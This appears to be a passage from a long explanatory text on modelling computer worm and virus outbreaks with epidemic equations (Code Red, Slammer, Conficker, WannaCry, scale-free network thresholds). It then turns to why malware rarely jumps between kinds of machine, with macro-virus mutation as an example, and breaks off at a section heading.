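To limit double counting, the researchers counted the different addresses in each hour, since few machines change address within an hour, and averaged the hourly counts over a week. This method misses machines that were switched off or shared an address, so the researchers treat the result as a lower bound.

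### Slammer and the limits of bandwidth

Slammer attacked Microsoft's SQL Server database software on 25 January 2003. Code Red had to wait for each target to answer, but Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte packet, which an infected machine could send without waiting for a reply. How quickly the machine could send copies depended only on the capacity of its connection. A link of 100 megabits per second can carry about 31,000 of these packets per second.

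Researchers found that Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines and that the number doubled about every 8.5 seconds during the first minute. That gives a *K* of 0.082 per second, or 4.9 per minute, which is more than 160 times the value for Code Red. With 75,000 vulnerable machines, the equation implies that each infected machine sent about 4,700 probes per second. The researchers observed an average of roughly 4,000 in the early phase, so the equation is within a fifth of the measurement. The number of vulnerable machines may have been higher than 75,000, and 88,000 would remove the difference.

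After the first minute, the equation fails. If *K* had stayed constant and the outbreak had begun on one machine, Slammer would have infected 90% of its targets in 2 minutes and 45 seconds, but it took up to ten minutes. At the early rate, 75,000 machines would have sent 300 million probes per second, but the total levelled off at about 55 million after three minutes. The worm's own packets had filled many of the links between infected machines and the rest of the Internet, so new infections added less and less traffic. The equation treats *s* as constant, but it fell as *a* rose, which stretched out the upper half of the S.

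### A model with people and congestion

Zou and colleagues argued that something similar had happened to Code Red. Their main evidence was a fall in probes per hour between 20:00 UTC and midnight on 19 July. Under da/dt = *Ka*(1 − *a*), the number of infected machines can only rise or level off, so no choice of *K* can reproduce that fall.

They proposed two causes, which is why they called their version the two-factor model. People were cleaning, patching and disconnecting machines, including machines that the worm hadn't reached yet. And the flood of probes to unusual addresses overloaded some routers, the devices that pass traffic between networks, so that a few ran out of memory and restarted. (Researchers disagreed at the time about whether the worm had also disturbed the Internet's main routing system.)

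In the notation used for the SIR model, with *Q* for machines that owners protect before infection, the two-factor model is:

dS/dt = −β(t)SI/N − μS(I + R)/N

dI/dt = β(t)SI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

dQ/dt = μS(I + R)/N

β(t) = β₀(1 − I/N)^η

The μ (mu) term represents awareness. Owners of healthy machines protect them faster as more machines have ever had the worm (*I* + *R*). The last line represents congestion, and η (eta) sets how strongly it slows the worm. Zou and colleagues used η = 3, so β falls to an eighth of its starting value when half of all machines are infectious. If η, γ and μ are all zero, the model reduces to the simple equation.

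Their curve rises, peaks and declines much as the hourly counts did on 19 July. But they chose γ, μ, η and β₀ to produce that match, and had no separate measurement of how much congestion slowed each machine. Heavier congestion combined with slower patching might give a similar curve. They showed the two curves side by side on a graph but reported no numerical error.

Estimates of how much of the vulnerable population Code Red had infected depend on the model. Staniford and colleagues concluded from the simple equation that the worm had found most of its targets a few hours before midnight. Zou and colleagues put the infected share at only about 60% at 19:00 UTC. Both are estimates, because nobody had counted the vulnerable servers that escaped infection. If many escaped, *N* was larger than 359,000, and a *K* of 1.8 would require fewer than six probes per second.

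Their simulations also showed that chance matters little in a large outbreak. They ran each version of the model 100 times with a million machines, 10 of them infected at the start. In the two-factor version, the highest and lowest runs never differed by more than 0.227% of the population. With so many machines, chance effects average out, so equations that track only averages are good enough.

### Conficker over six years

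Code Red's first wave lasted less than a day. Conficker was still active years after its release, and the effort that people put into removing it changed over that time. Märtens and colleagues took the SIS model and let the cure rate vary:

dy/dt = βry(1 − y) − δ(t)y

Here *y* is the infected share, *r* is the number of machines each machine can reach, and δ(*t*) is the cure rate at time *t*. They fitted δ as a flexible curve, adjusting it until the model matched 280 weeks of sinkhole data, rather than deriving it from records of clean-up work. Before fitting, they removed the tenth of the data points that lay farthest from their neighbours. Since they didn't know how many machines were vulnerable, they set the peak of *y* at 90%.

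With five adjustable parameters, the model reached an adjusted R² of 0.99 for the worldwide data. (R² is the share of the variation that a model accounts for, and the adjustment penalises extra parameters.) The ordinary SIR model, with four adjustable parameters, also reached 0.99. The two models fit the same six years equally well, even though a cleaned machine can catch the worm again in SIS but not in SIR, so the fit cannot show how common reinfection was.

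The flexible model did better on smaller groups of machines. It generally beat SIR in 40 countries, in some of which the level of infection was nearly constant in the later years, a pattern SIR cannot produce. But every model fitted poorly on 4 of the 30 networks with the most infected addresses. Märtens and colleagues write that many combinations of parameter values give similar curves, which makes it nearly impossible to draw confident conclusions about security from those values.

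### WannaCry in a laboratory

Laboratory outbreaks avoid most of the counting problems. *Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models* (Chernikova, Gozzi and colleagues, 2022) uses records of WannaCry spreading among 51 virtual machines (simulated computers) with no outside connection. The 15 recorded outbreaks differed in how many threads the worm used and how long it paused between scans.

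The pauses between attacks from one infected machine varied much more than they would if it attacked at a constant average rate. Chernikova and colleagues therefore extended the SIR model with a dormant state for machines that are still infected but have temporarily stopped attacking. They call this model SIIDR, for susceptible, infected, infected dormant and recovered. An infected machine becomes dormant at one rate and active again at another. The dormant state delays infections without preventing any, so R0 is still the infection rate divided by the recovery rate.

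They compared the models with the Akaike information criterion, a score that falls as the match improves and rises with each extra parameter, so lower is better. SIIDR had the lowest score in 14 of the 15 traces. In the trace with eight threads and a pause of five seconds, for example, it scored −121, compared with −35 for SIR and 104 for SIS. The exception was the slowest setting, with one thread and a pause of 20 seconds, where SIIDR scored 700 and a model with an incubation period scored −63.

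These scores rank models on the same data but don't show how far the best one is from the truth. Each trace contains only 5 to 10 infected machines, so a single chance infection can noticeably change the curve, and the estimated rates are uncertain. For the trace with eight threads and a five-second pause, the mean infection rate was 0.45 (standard deviation 0.27) and the mean recovery rate was 0.63 (standard deviation 0.24). Dividing the first mean by the second gives an R0 of about 0.7, which is below the threshold for growth even though the worm had spread from one machine to several.

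### Malware that doesn't spread from victim to victim

All the models so far assume that infected machines infect others. Much malware doesn't work that way. A criminal may put it on a website, where it infects visitors who never pass it on. The biological counterpart is a contaminated food factory. Levy, Rubin and Yom-Tov (2019), in *Modeling infection methods of computer malware in the presence of vaccinations*, wrote down an equation for each case:

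Peer-to-peer: dI/dt = βSI − γI

Central source: dI/dt = βS − γI

A model of infections from a website differs from the standard epidemic model only in omitting *I*, the number of people already infected. New infections depend on how many people have yet to visit the site, so they are highest on the first day and then decline, with no exponential rise.

Levy and colleagues used reports from Microsoft's Defender antivirus program from April 2017 to April 2018, and kept malicious files found on at least 200 machines. For each file, they computed possible curves under both equations and picked the curve that correlated best with daily new infections. Of 130 files that antivirus updates had blocked late or not at all, 99 fitted the central-source equation better and 31 the peer-to-peer equation.

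Both sets of curves fitted loosely, with an average correlation of 0.30 overall and only 0.16 for the files in the peer-to-peer group. A security expert tried to determine how a sample of files had spread, and could do so for 18. Fitting the curves classified all 6 peer-to-peer files correctly but misclassified 5 of the 12 central-source files as peer-to-peer. If the larger set contained the same kind of error, fewer than 31 of its 130 files spread from machine to machine, and the standard epidemic equations were wrong for more than three quarters of the set.

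### A neural network fitted to Code Red

Researchers are still improving how well epidemic models fit Code Red. In 2026, Kumar and colleagues added a neural network to epidemic equations. Their model, E-UDE, fit 963 half-hourly readings of the worm's probes with an average error of about 13%.

The correlation of 0.964 in the test does not by itself show a close fit. Correlation measures only whether two curves rise and fall together, so it can be high even when one curve is far too high throughout. A classical equation reached a correlation of 0.983 on the same data, although its typical error was almost four times as large (2,464 compared with 635).

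The fitted rates are a bigger problem. In E-UDE, an infected machine infects about 0.0026 others per hour, whereas Staniford and colleagues estimated 1.8 for the same worm. Infected machines return to the susceptible state at a rate of 1.36 per hour, so the modeled worm would die out almost immediately if it had to spread by itself. Nearly all the growth has to come from the neural network and the smoothed probe record supplied as input, so the model is largely reproducing its input.

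### When to trust a fit

The simple equation works best for a worm that picks addresses at random, has many thousands of possible targets, and finishes spreading before owners react or network links fill up. Even small departures from these conditions can make it inaccurate. Code Red II, an unrelated worm released in August 2001, used the same flaw as Code Red but sent seven out of eight probes to addresses that began with the same digits as its own. This helped it spread quickly through company networks once it was past the firewall. Staniford and colleagues said it was much harder to model, because its speed depends on how the vulnerable machines are clustered. Nimda, which followed in September, used at least five ways of spreading, each with its own rate.

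A good fit to a finished outbreak is weaker evidence for a model than a correct forecast, because the researcher can see where the curve levels off and choose parameters to match. Early in an outbreak, the curve is almost exponential and looks the same for many values of *N*, so the final size is hard to predict from it.

Some of this work has passed harder tests. Staniford and colleagues' analysis of the July outbreak suggested that a new version of Code Red was choosing its addresses properly at random, and analysts who disassembled the worm then confirmed this. Levy and colleagues predicted the total number of machines each file would infect, using only the first 30 days of its record. The rank correlation between predicted and actual totals was 0.84, so the method distinguished large outbreaks from small ones well, although individual predictions could be far off.

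A forecast based on Code Red's July outbreak would have overestimated how fast the worm spread when it became active again on 1 August 2001. The same equation again fitted the probe counts, but with a *K* of about 0.7, so the worm took about an hour to double, rather than the 23 minutes expected from July's *K*. The code hadn't changed, so *s* should have been the same, and the drop in *K* means that *N* had fallen to a little under 40% of its July value. Owners had fixed more than half of the vulnerable servers in less than two weeks.

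## Why does fast early growth say so little about how far a worm will reach?

The early growth rate of an outbreak shows how easily malware infects the machines it reaches first. Those machines are often unusual. For example, their owners may open every attachment, or the machines may be in an office where all the computers trust each other. Growth slows when the malware runs out of machines like these. The SIR model assumes the first thousand infected machines are typical of the rest, so it predicts a large outbreak from a fast start. Records of real malware show that this prediction is often wrong.

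### Early growth and reach in 140,000 outbreaks

*Initial growth rates of malware epidemics fail to predict their reach* (Muchnik, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence. The researchers compared growth in the first 72 hours with final reach for 139,962 strains of malware that appeared between April 2017 and December 2018 and infected more than 200 machines each. Their data came from Microsoft Defender, which ran on over half a billion computers, more than half of all Windows machines. Each Defender report identified the machine, the malicious file and the time of infection.

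Most of the outbreaks were small. The median strain infected 407 machines, but a few much larger outbreaks raised the mean to 915. Faster early growth was correlated with a smaller reach among strains that infected up to a few thousand machines, which were the great majority, and with a larger reach among the few largest outbreaks. In an SIR model where all machines are alike and owners remove the malware at the same rate, faster early growth always means a larger reach.

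To explain this, Muchnik and colleagues measured each machine's susceptibility by counting the different strains Defender found on it over the 21 months. The vast majority of machines had none. Among the rest, the counts roughly followed a power law, in which machines with 20 strains were about one-seventh as common as those with 10. The 0.6% of machines with the most infections accounted for 10% of all infections.

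This measure doesn't distinguish a poorly protected computer from one that is exposed to a lot of malware, perhaps because its owner downloads pirated games. Either kind is likely to catch a new strain early. Once the malware has infected these machines, the remaining ones are harder to infect on average, so each infected machine infects fewer others and the outbreak collapses.

The researchers reproduced this pattern in simulated SIR outbreaks where each machine had its own fixed chance of infection. They then looked for it in the real data, using strains that had reached 85% of their final spread within 72 hours. The machines these strains infected first were more susceptible than those infected later.

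In their first 72 hours, the few strains that spread widely infected fewer of the highly susceptible machines, and more of the machines that malware usually misses, than other strains did. Outbreak size alone could have produced this pattern, because there are so few highly susceptible machines that any large outbreak has to go beyond them. To check, Muchnik and colleagues ran a simulation that kept each strain's reach but picked its victims at random, with each machine's chance of being picked proportional to its susceptibility. Large and small outbreaks in the simulation had equally susceptible victims, so size alone does not explain the pattern.

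They call the susceptibility of the early victims an "excellent classifier" of far-reaching outbreaks, but their main text gives no error rate. They also did not study why some strains mostly infected ordinary machines. One plausible reason is that those strains used an exploit that needs no action by the user, which works as well on a careful owner's computer as on a careless one's. WannaCry, which appeared during the study period, used such an exploit.

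The study covers all malware, and most of the files that Levy and colleagues classified were of kinds that don't spread from victim to victim, so it is strong evidence about malware in general but weaker evidence about worms. It also leaves out every strain that infected 200 machines or fewer, so it can't show whether early growth distinguishes those strains from the ones that infected more.

### The same start with very different reach

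Suppose two networks each have 100,000 machines, 10 of them infected. Each infected machine attacks 50 others a day, chosen at random, and owners clean up a quarter of the infected machines each day. In the uniform network, every attack has a 1% chance of success. In the mixed network, attacks succeed 90% of the time on the 1,000 machines with careless owners and about 0.1% of the time on the other 99,000. The average chance of success is 1% in both networks, so both have a β of 0.5 per day and an R0 of 2.

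| Day | Infected, uniform network | Infected, mixed network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 31 | 30 |
| 10 | 93 | 81 |
| 15 | 282 | 167 |
| 20 | 845 | 217 |
| Total by the end | About 80,000 | About 1,100 |

After five days, the difference between the two outbreaks is small enough to be due to chance, but the one in the uniform network eventually infects more than 70 times as many machines.

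In the mixed network, the number of infected machines starts to fall once fewer than about 440 of the careless owners' machines are left to infect. By then, an infected machine infects fewer than 0.25 others per day, which is less than the removal rate. If only the ordinary machines were left, an infected machine would infect 0.05 others per day for an average of four days. That gives an R0 of 0.2, which is too low for the malware to have spread among those machines alone.

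Izyumtseva, KhudaBukhsh and colleagues (2026), in *From Individual-Based Stochastic Epidemics to Heterogeneous SIR Equations*, worked out the general theory. For an outbreak that starts from very few machines, their result can be written as:

r = 1 − Σ pⱼ e^(−xⱼ R0 r)

Here *r* is the share of machines infected by the end, *p*ⱼ is the share of machines in group *j*, and *x*ⱼ is that group's susceptibility divided by the average. The uniform network has one group, with *x* = 1, and the equation gives an *r* of about 0.80. In the mixed network, 1% of machines have *x* = 90 and 99% have *x* ≈ 0.1, which gives an *r* of 0.011. Reach differs because it depends on the whole distribution of *x*, while early growth depends only on the average, which is 1 in both networks.

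Izyumtseva and colleagues also proved that the average susceptibility of the machines not yet infected falls at a rate equal to the variance of susceptibility among them, when time is measured by accumulated exposure to infection. The more susceptibility varies between machines, the sooner the early growth rate stops describing the worm's spread. For a given average susceptibility, a worm always reaches furthest when all machines are equally susceptible.

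The last result depends on holding the average fixed. If the 1,000 careless owners in the example became as careful as everyone else, the population would be uniform, but the outbreak would die out almost at once, making it smaller than in the mixed population. A small, very susceptible group can let malware spread when it would otherwise die out, and can also make the early outbreak look much more dangerous than it is.

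Early growth can also be a poor guide to how far an e-mail worm will spread. One early model gave each user a fixed probability of opening an infected attachment. Serazzi and Zanero objected that its averages were misleading, because most experienced users never open such attachments while inexperienced users open them every time.

### Kephart and White's threshold

Machines also differ in how many others they can infect. In the model that Kephart and White published in 1991, each computer could infect only the computers it was connected to. Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues, in *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks*, give the equation. With *b* for the infection rate along one connection and ⟨*k*⟩ for the average number of connections per computer, it reads:

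dI/dt = b⟨k⟩I(1 − I/N) − γI

This is the SIS model with β = *b*⟨*k*⟩. An infection can spread only if *b*/γ is above a threshold:

b/γ > 1/⟨k⟩

If each computer exchanges disks with six others, the virus keeps spreading only if it passes along each connection at more than a sixth of the rate at which owners remove it. Above that threshold, the infected share settles at 1 − 1/R0, where R0 is the average number of computers that one infected computer would infect if all the others were clean.

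Real viruses did not fit this equation well. White and colleagues tracked incidents among several hundred thousand PCs for six years. Stoned, one of the most common viruses, first turned up in an incident in 1989 and was still around in the mid-1990s, but it never caused more than about half an incident per 1,000 PCs per quarter.

Suppose a virus settles at one infected machine in 1,000. The equation then requires an R0 of 1.001, so the virus would disappear if owners cleaned up their machines just 0.2% faster. If machines stayed infected for a month on average, the number infected would have taken 58 years to double early on. One virus might happen to lie that close to the threshold of 1, but it would be a strange coincidence if many did.

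IBM's *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) gave a partial explanation for the slow spread of viruses, which was that people exchanged software within small groups. In a group of colleagues who share disks mostly with each other, an infected machine soon has few uninfected contacts left. White and colleagues found that growth could then be roughly linear, so a virus might be well above the threshold and still take years to become common. The companies in their sample also managed virus incidents centrally, so they probably removed infections faster than most PC owners did.

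### Networks with a few highly connected machines

In 2001, the physicists Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani offered another explanation in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*. They analysed virus reports that the trade journal *Virus Bulletin* had collected from February 1996 to March 2000. They argued that the problem was the threshold, because it assumes that all computers have roughly the same number of connections. In a scale-free network, most machines have a few connections but some, called hubs, have hundreds or thousands, so there is no typical number.

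They kept the SIS model but tracked machines with different numbers of connections separately. Let ρₖ be the infected share of machines with *k* connections, and let λ be *b*/γ. If time is measured in average infection lengths, then:

dρₖ/dt = −ρₖ + λk(1 − ρₖ)Θ

Θ (theta) is the probability that a randomly chosen connection leads to an infected machine. When the infection reaches a steady level, the left side is zero. If infection is also rare, ρₖ ≈ λ*k*Θ, so a machine with 100 connections is about 100 times as likely to be infected as a machine with one.

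Hubs matter a second time because they are at the end of so many connections. A machine with *k* connections counts *k* times in Θ:

Θ = Σ kP(k)ρₖ / ⟨k⟩

*P*(*k*) is the share of machines that have *k* connections. Substituting λ*k*Θ for ρₖ gives Θ = λΘ⟨*k*²⟩/⟨*k*⟩, where ⟨*k*²⟩ is the average of the squared number of connections. The infection can sustain itself only if:

λ > ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩

If every machine has six connections, the threshold ⟨*k*⟩/⟨*k*²⟩ is 6/36, or one sixth, as in Kephart and White's model. In a scale-free network, a few hubs account for most of ⟨*k*²⟩, the average of the squared number of connections. As the network grows, it acquires larger hubs, so ⟨*k*²⟩ grows without limit and the threshold approaches zero. On an infinitely large network of this kind, any virus could persist, however weakly it spread.

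Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani tested this with simulations in a longer paper, *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks*. They found a threshold of 0.164, close to the predicted 0.167, on a network where machines had similar numbers of connections, six on average. They found no threshold on a scale-free network with the same average.

This would explain how a virus can be both rare and persistent. In their main example, a scale-free network in which every machine has at least *m* connections, the infected share settles at about 2e^(−1/(*m*λ)). With *m* = 3, a λ of 0.05 gives one infected machine in about 400, and a λ of 0.04 gives one in about 2,100. A wide range of weak viruses would therefore survive at low levels without R0 having to be almost exactly 1. Under Kephart and White's equation, a virus with either of these λ values would die out.

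### A threshold for any network

Two networks can have the same numbers of connections per machine and still be wired very differently. Chakrabarti and colleagues therefore derived a threshold from the full list of connections. They write the list as an adjacency matrix, a table with a row and a column for every machine and a 1 wherever two machines are connected. While an infection is rare, multiplying the current infection probabilities by this matrix shows where the next infections are likely to appear. Repeated multiplication eventually increases the numbers by the same factor each time, and this factor is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, Λ. The threshold is:

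b/γ = 1/Λ

In a star-shaped network, the new threshold can be far lower than the older one. Suppose one server is connected to 10,000 PCs that have no other connections. The average number of connections is about two, so Kephart and White's threshold is one half. The largest eigenvalue is the square root of 10,000, so the new threshold is 1/100. An infected server infects roughly 10,000 × *b*/γ PCs, and each of them has a chance of about *b*/γ of reinfecting the server after someone cleans it. The product, 10,000 × (*b*/γ)², exceeds 1 when *b*/γ is above 1/100.

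The derivation assumes that neighbours' infections are independent of each other, which is not quite true. Ganesh and colleagues later reached the same threshold by a different method, so the result doesn't rest on that assumption alone. A finite SIS outbreak always ends eventually, because at some point every machine will happen to be clean at once. The threshold separates outbreaks that end quickly from those that might, as Chakrabarti and colleagues put it, last as long as the universe.

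### How well the network answer holds up

Real networks are finite, so they have a largest hub and a threshold above zero. In *Immunization of complex networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani themselves calculated that the threshold for their main example is about 2/(*m* ln *N*), which falls very slowly as the network grows. With *m* = 3, it is 0.097 for a thousand machines, 0.048 for a million and 0.032 for a billion, compared with 0.167 for a network without hubs. A virus with a λ of 0.04 would die out in a network of a million machines, so hubs explain its survival only if the network is much larger.

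Even so, hubs lower the threshold considerably. *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks* compares networks with and without hubs, limiting the largest hub to between 100 and 1,000 connections. For one common type of scale-free network, the threshold was about a tenth of what it would be without hubs. An analyst who assumes that every node has the same number of connections could conclude that a virus is below the threshold when it is well above it.

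The way the hubs are connected can cancel this effect. In *Epidemic threshold in structured scale-free networks*, Eguíluz and Klemm studied networks with many tight clusters, where a machine's neighbours are often connected to each other. They found that clustering like the Internet's protects a network against viruses. Chakrabarti and colleagues give Eguíluz and Klemm's threshold as 1/(⟨*k*⟩ − 1). For six connections, this is 0.2, slightly higher than Kephart and White's value.

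More basically, many of these studies used the wrong network. Researchers had found hubs among the routers that carry Internet traffic, and simulated worms on maps of those routers. Vlachos, Kalliamvakou and Spinellis (2007), in *Simulating Bandwidth-Limited Worms*, point out that routers relay a worm's packets but don't get infected. The worm's spread depends on which machines an infected machine can contact. A worm that chooses random addresses can contact any of them directly, so no machine is a hub in this sense, although machines with faster connections send more copies. The simple equation for random probing had already described Code Red's spread without a network map.

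Hubs are more relevant to worms that follow people's contacts. Newman, Forrest and Balthrop (2002), in *Email networks and the spread of computer viruses*, used address books from a large computer installation to map the network an e-mail virus would follow. The connections have a direction, because having someone's address does not mean they have yours. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's analysis is much closer to this kind of network than to Slammer's, but its equations treat every connection as two-way.

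Firewalls and private addresses complicate both pictures. Most home and office computers have an address that is valid only inside their own network. They can open connections to the Internet, but their router normally blocks connections started from outside. Serazzi and Zanero also cite research in which up to 5% of the public address space in use was unreachable from various parts of the Internet. Vlachos and colleagues treat these barriers as a minor complication, which is reasonable for a worm that only probes public servers, but not for one like WannaCry that also searches the local network. If someone brings an infected laptop into an office with 500 unpatched PCs, the worm may infect all of them within minutes and then spread no further. Its early growth rate would reflect conditions in the office and be almost useless for predicting its spread across the rest of the Internet.

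### Different outbreaks with the same early curve

The early part of an outbreak contains too little information to predict its reach, even without hubs, firewalls or careless owners. Early growth in the SIR model depends on β − γ, so measuring growth of 0.25 per day gives the difference between the two rates but not either rate.

| β per day | γ per day | R0 | Early doubling time | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
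| 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 | 2.8 days | 99.7% |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 2 | 2.8 days | 80% |
| 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 2.8 days | 37% |

All three outbreaks look the same at first, even though the worm in the first row spreads slowly and almost nobody removes it, while the worm in the last row spreads quickly and owners remove it within a day on average. The early curve also doesn't show how many machines are susceptible, and the percentages are shares of that number.

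A good fit to the first few days also doesn't show which model is right. *Characterizing the Initial Phase of Epidemic Growth on some Empirical Networks* (2017) lists variants of the SIR model that all start with exponential growth, including SIS models, models with several types of host, and some models with households or networks.

The number of early reports also depends on how hard people look for infections. In the two weeks before 6 March 1992, virus incidents in IBM's sample rose to a record level because news stories about Michelangelo had led people to check their PCs, not because viruses were spreading faster. People found old infections of all kinds, including about three times as many cases of Stoned as of Michelangelo. A model fitted to those two weeks would have predicted explosive growth, but reports soon fell below their earlier level because people had already found many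 of the infections.

Other measurements can narrow the range. If researchers can see when infected machines stop sending probes, they can estimate γ directly and then calculate β from the growth rate. Analysts can also disassemble the worm's code to find out how it chooses its targets. Unequal susceptibility is harder to detect because doing so requires a record of each machine's past infections.

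Waiting also makes reach easier to predict. Levy and colleagues ranked outbreaks by size, but they had 30 days of data for each. After a month, many outbreaks have probably begun to slow down, so the curve contains information about reach that it lacked after 72 hours.

### What disease outbreaks have in common with this

*Heterogeneity in susceptibility dictates the order of epidemiological models* (2020) notes that models of disease also often predict larger epidemics than occur, and finds that allowing for unequal susceptibility improves the predictions significantly. Its model assumes that highly susceptible people are no more likely than others to infect someone else. This may be wrong, since a person who meets many people has more chances both to catch a disease and to pass it on. The two-network example above makes the same assumption about computers.

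Muchnik and colleagues also cite a contest to forecast seasonal dengue fever, in which forecasts from 16 teams varied widely in quality and were particularly poor in seasons with many cases. Another of their examples is a survey of measles research that collected 58 estimates of R0. Most were between 4 and 18, but the highest was 770.

Local contact slows the spread of diseases, as it slowed the viruses that people carried on diskettes. According to *The Western Africa Ebola Virus Disease Epidemic*, total AIDS cases in the United States grew roughly with the cube of time in the 1980s, though most modellers had expected exponential growth. Under cubic growth, a total that doubles in six months at year two takes about two years to double at year eight. In *Is it growing exponentially fast?*, Chowell and Viboud (2016) used simulations to examine how wrongly assuming exponential growth affects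 forecasts.

Part of the problem is specific to computers. Antivirus companies can remove a strain from millions of machines with one update, whereas people recover from a disease one at a time. A malware outbreak can therefore end abruptly, regardless of how fast it grew or how many susceptible machines are left.

The contact network also depends much more on the malware than a human contact network does on the disease. Influenza and HIV spread through different kinds of human contact, but neither can directly reach a random person on another continent. A programmer can write a worm that contacts random computers anywhere in the world, or one that follows address books. The same computers may therefore form a network with hubs for one worm and without hubs for another, so measurements of the first network may be useless for the second.

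Researchers have far better records of infections in computers than in people. Muchnik and colleagues note that laboratories confirmed fewer than 10% of the estimated deaths in the 2009–2010 influenza pandemic, and that doctors rarely have patient histories detailed enough to show how susceptible each person was. Defender recorded the infections it detected on each machine over 21 months, so researchers could see what kinds of machines a new strain infected in its first three days.

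## Why does malware not jump between kinds of machine as pathogens jump between species?

A flu virus from birds can become a human disease, but no known Windows worm has turned itself into an iPhone worm. A pathogen makes huge numbers of imperfect copies of itself, and a few of them may be able to infect a new species. A worm that doesn't run an AI model copies itself exactly, so it can spread only among the kinds of machine that its author wrote it for or that other programmers have made compatible. Malware has reached new kinds of machine many times, but in the best-known cases someone had written the software that made this possible.

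### How a pathogen establishes itself in a new species

In a host jump, a pathogen establishes itself in a species it did not infect before. According to *Emerging pathogen evolution* (Bonneaud and Longdon, 2020), the pathogen has to come into contact with the new host, infect it, and then pass between members of the new species often enough to persist. Most pathogens fail to infect the new host or to spread within its species. Rabies, for instance, often infects new species, but according to *Comparison of intra- and inter-host genetic diversity in rabies virus*, most of these infections soon die out.

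Successful jumps often start from partial compatibility. Related species have similar cells and immune defences, so a virus adapted to chimpanzees may also reproduce in humans, though poorly. Even then, it makes many copies, some with errors. Most errors harm the virus, but a variant that works better in the new host leaves more copies and gradually replaces the others. In laboratory experiments, H5N1 bird flu needed only a handful of mutations to spread better between mammals in airborne droplets. *The evolutionary drivers and correlates of viral host jumps* compares related viruses and finds more mutations in lineages that moved to a new host than in those that did not.

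Some of the variants that help a pathogen infect a new species may exist before the jump. *SIVsm Quasispecies Adaptation to a New Simian Host* (Demma, Logsdon and colleagues, 2005) reports a highly varied population of the virus SIV within individual sooty mangabeys, which are African monkeys, and examines how it adapted to Asian macaques.

### What a worm needs on a new kind of machine

Suppose a worm infects Windows PCs through a flaw in their file-sharing service, and it contacts a phone. The phone probably doesn't run that service, so the worm has no flaw to exploit.

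Even if the phone had the same flaw, the worm's code would be wrong for the phone's processor. A program consists of numbers that stand for operations such as adding or copying, and the processors in most phones use different numbers for these operations than those in most PCs. The worm's code would not form a valid program on the phone, so the phone would stop running it.

The worm would also fail on a Linux laptop, even one with the same processor as a Windows laptop. Programs open files and network connections through a fixed set of requests to the operating system, and Windows and Linux use different sets.

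An exploit that almost fits a machine usually spreads no better than one that doesn't fit at all. A biological virus that binds weakly to human cells infects fewer of them, and selection can then improve the fit. But an exploit that puts its instructions a few bytes away from the right place typically crashes the service it attacks and leaves no copies for selection to improve. The Morris worm's finger attack, for example, would have failed on Suns however often the worm tried it.

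### Exact copies and changes of appearance

Copying errors give malware little chance to change gradually, because computers copy files almost perfectly and network software discards most packets that arrive damaged. The rare errors that remain usually break the program. Dave Chess of IBM compares machine code, the form in which a processor runs a program, to an eggshell. He explains in *Mushy Mutating Macros* that viruses in machine code tend to be so compact that nearly every byte matters, so a damaged copy is generally no longer a virus.

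*Darwin Inside the Machines* (Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami, 2011) estimates that programs for ordinary PC processors tolerate random changes in only a fraction of a percent of their code, whereas in languages designed for experiments on evolution, between several percent and tens of percent of changes leave a working program. Those experiments suggest that evolution works best when 10% to 40% of mutations are harmless, which is about the same range as for mutations in proteins.

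This difference grows quickly when a new ability takes several changes. Suppose it takes five, and the program has to keep working after each one. If 30% of random changes are harmless, about one copy in 400 survives five of them. If only 0.5% are harmless, about one in 320 billion survives, and hardly any of the survivors will have the right five changes.

Many viruses change from copy to copy by design. A polymorphic virus typically encrypts most of its code with a different key each time, so that an antivirus program can't find it by searching for a known sequence of bytes. A metamorphic virus rewrites its own instructions as different ones that do the same thing. Iliopoulos and colleagues call this "cryptic variation" because the virus's appearance changes but its behaviour doesn't. Every copy still needs the same operating system, and an antivirus program that detects the virus by its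 behaviour can stop all of them.

A copy that happens to escape a scanner survives longer than other copies. But it changes its appearance again when it replicates, so the copies it makes don't inherit the advantage, and selection cannot accumulate such advantages.

Stration, a family of e-mail worms that appeared in September 2006, did not produce its own variants. A program on servers controlled by its creators made them, and infected machines downloaded them. At Stration's peak, a new variant appeared as often as every 30 minutes, and in November 2006 the worm accounted for about a third of reported infections. A researcher who had only samples from infected machines might have inferred a very high mutation rate, even though the worm's own mutation rate was zero.

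### Macro viruses that changed by accident

Some viruses did change without an author's help. Chess calls macro viruses "mushy", like a lump of clay that keeps its general shape when pressed. A macro is closer to ordinary text than machine code is, and it often contains comments and other parts unrelated to spreading. Many macro viruses also carried several copies of the code that spread them.

Bontchev, in *Macro Virus Identification Problems*, adds that virus writers often included an instruction to ignore errors. When Word reached a damaged line in such a virus, it skipped to the next line that made sense. Such damage was common. Chess counted more than 70 variants of the NPAD virus and found that virtually all came from simple corruption. About half of NPAD's 100 lines were a payload that rarely ran, so damage there did not stop the virus from spreading.

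Other variants appeared when a virus lost some of its macros. Because of a bug, the Rapi virus did not copy all its macros when a user chose Save instead of Save As. The smaller virus could still spread, and it soon lost more macros and became a third version, which was stable. The Dzt virus had two macros, each of which could spread alone. On computers that also had the older Concept virus, some antivirus programs mistakenly removed only one of Dzt's macros, which created a new virus.

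Macro viruses could also gain code. Many copied their macros by name, so if a user's macro had replaced a viral one with the same name, the virus copied the user's macro to the next document. Some variants of the Showoff virus contain a macro that came from another virus, Rapi. Iliopoulos and colleagues compare such exchanges to bacteria passing genes to one another.

With this much variation, selection can favor some strains over others. Chess imagines a virus that displays a silly message every March, which prompts its victims to remove it. If a harmless macro happens to replace the one that displays the message, the new strain spreads unnoticed and should outlast the original. Iliopoulos and colleagues report a similar case, in which random damage to an unneeded part of CIH, a Windows virus in machine code, produced a variant that most scanners missed.

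*Introduction to Macro Viruses* reports over 1,800 macro viruses at the end of May 1997, counting every single-bit difference as a new variant. But this count is a poor measure of new abilities, because most of these accidents removed or damaged something. Antivirus researchers called the reduced versions of viruses like Rapi "devolved", and Virus Bulletin's *Macro Viruses* (1999) notes that some of them could no longer replicate. None of the accidents described here let a virus infect a program it could not infect before. Chess expected the most important new macro viruses to be ones that people wrote on purpose.

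### Could malware evolve by design?

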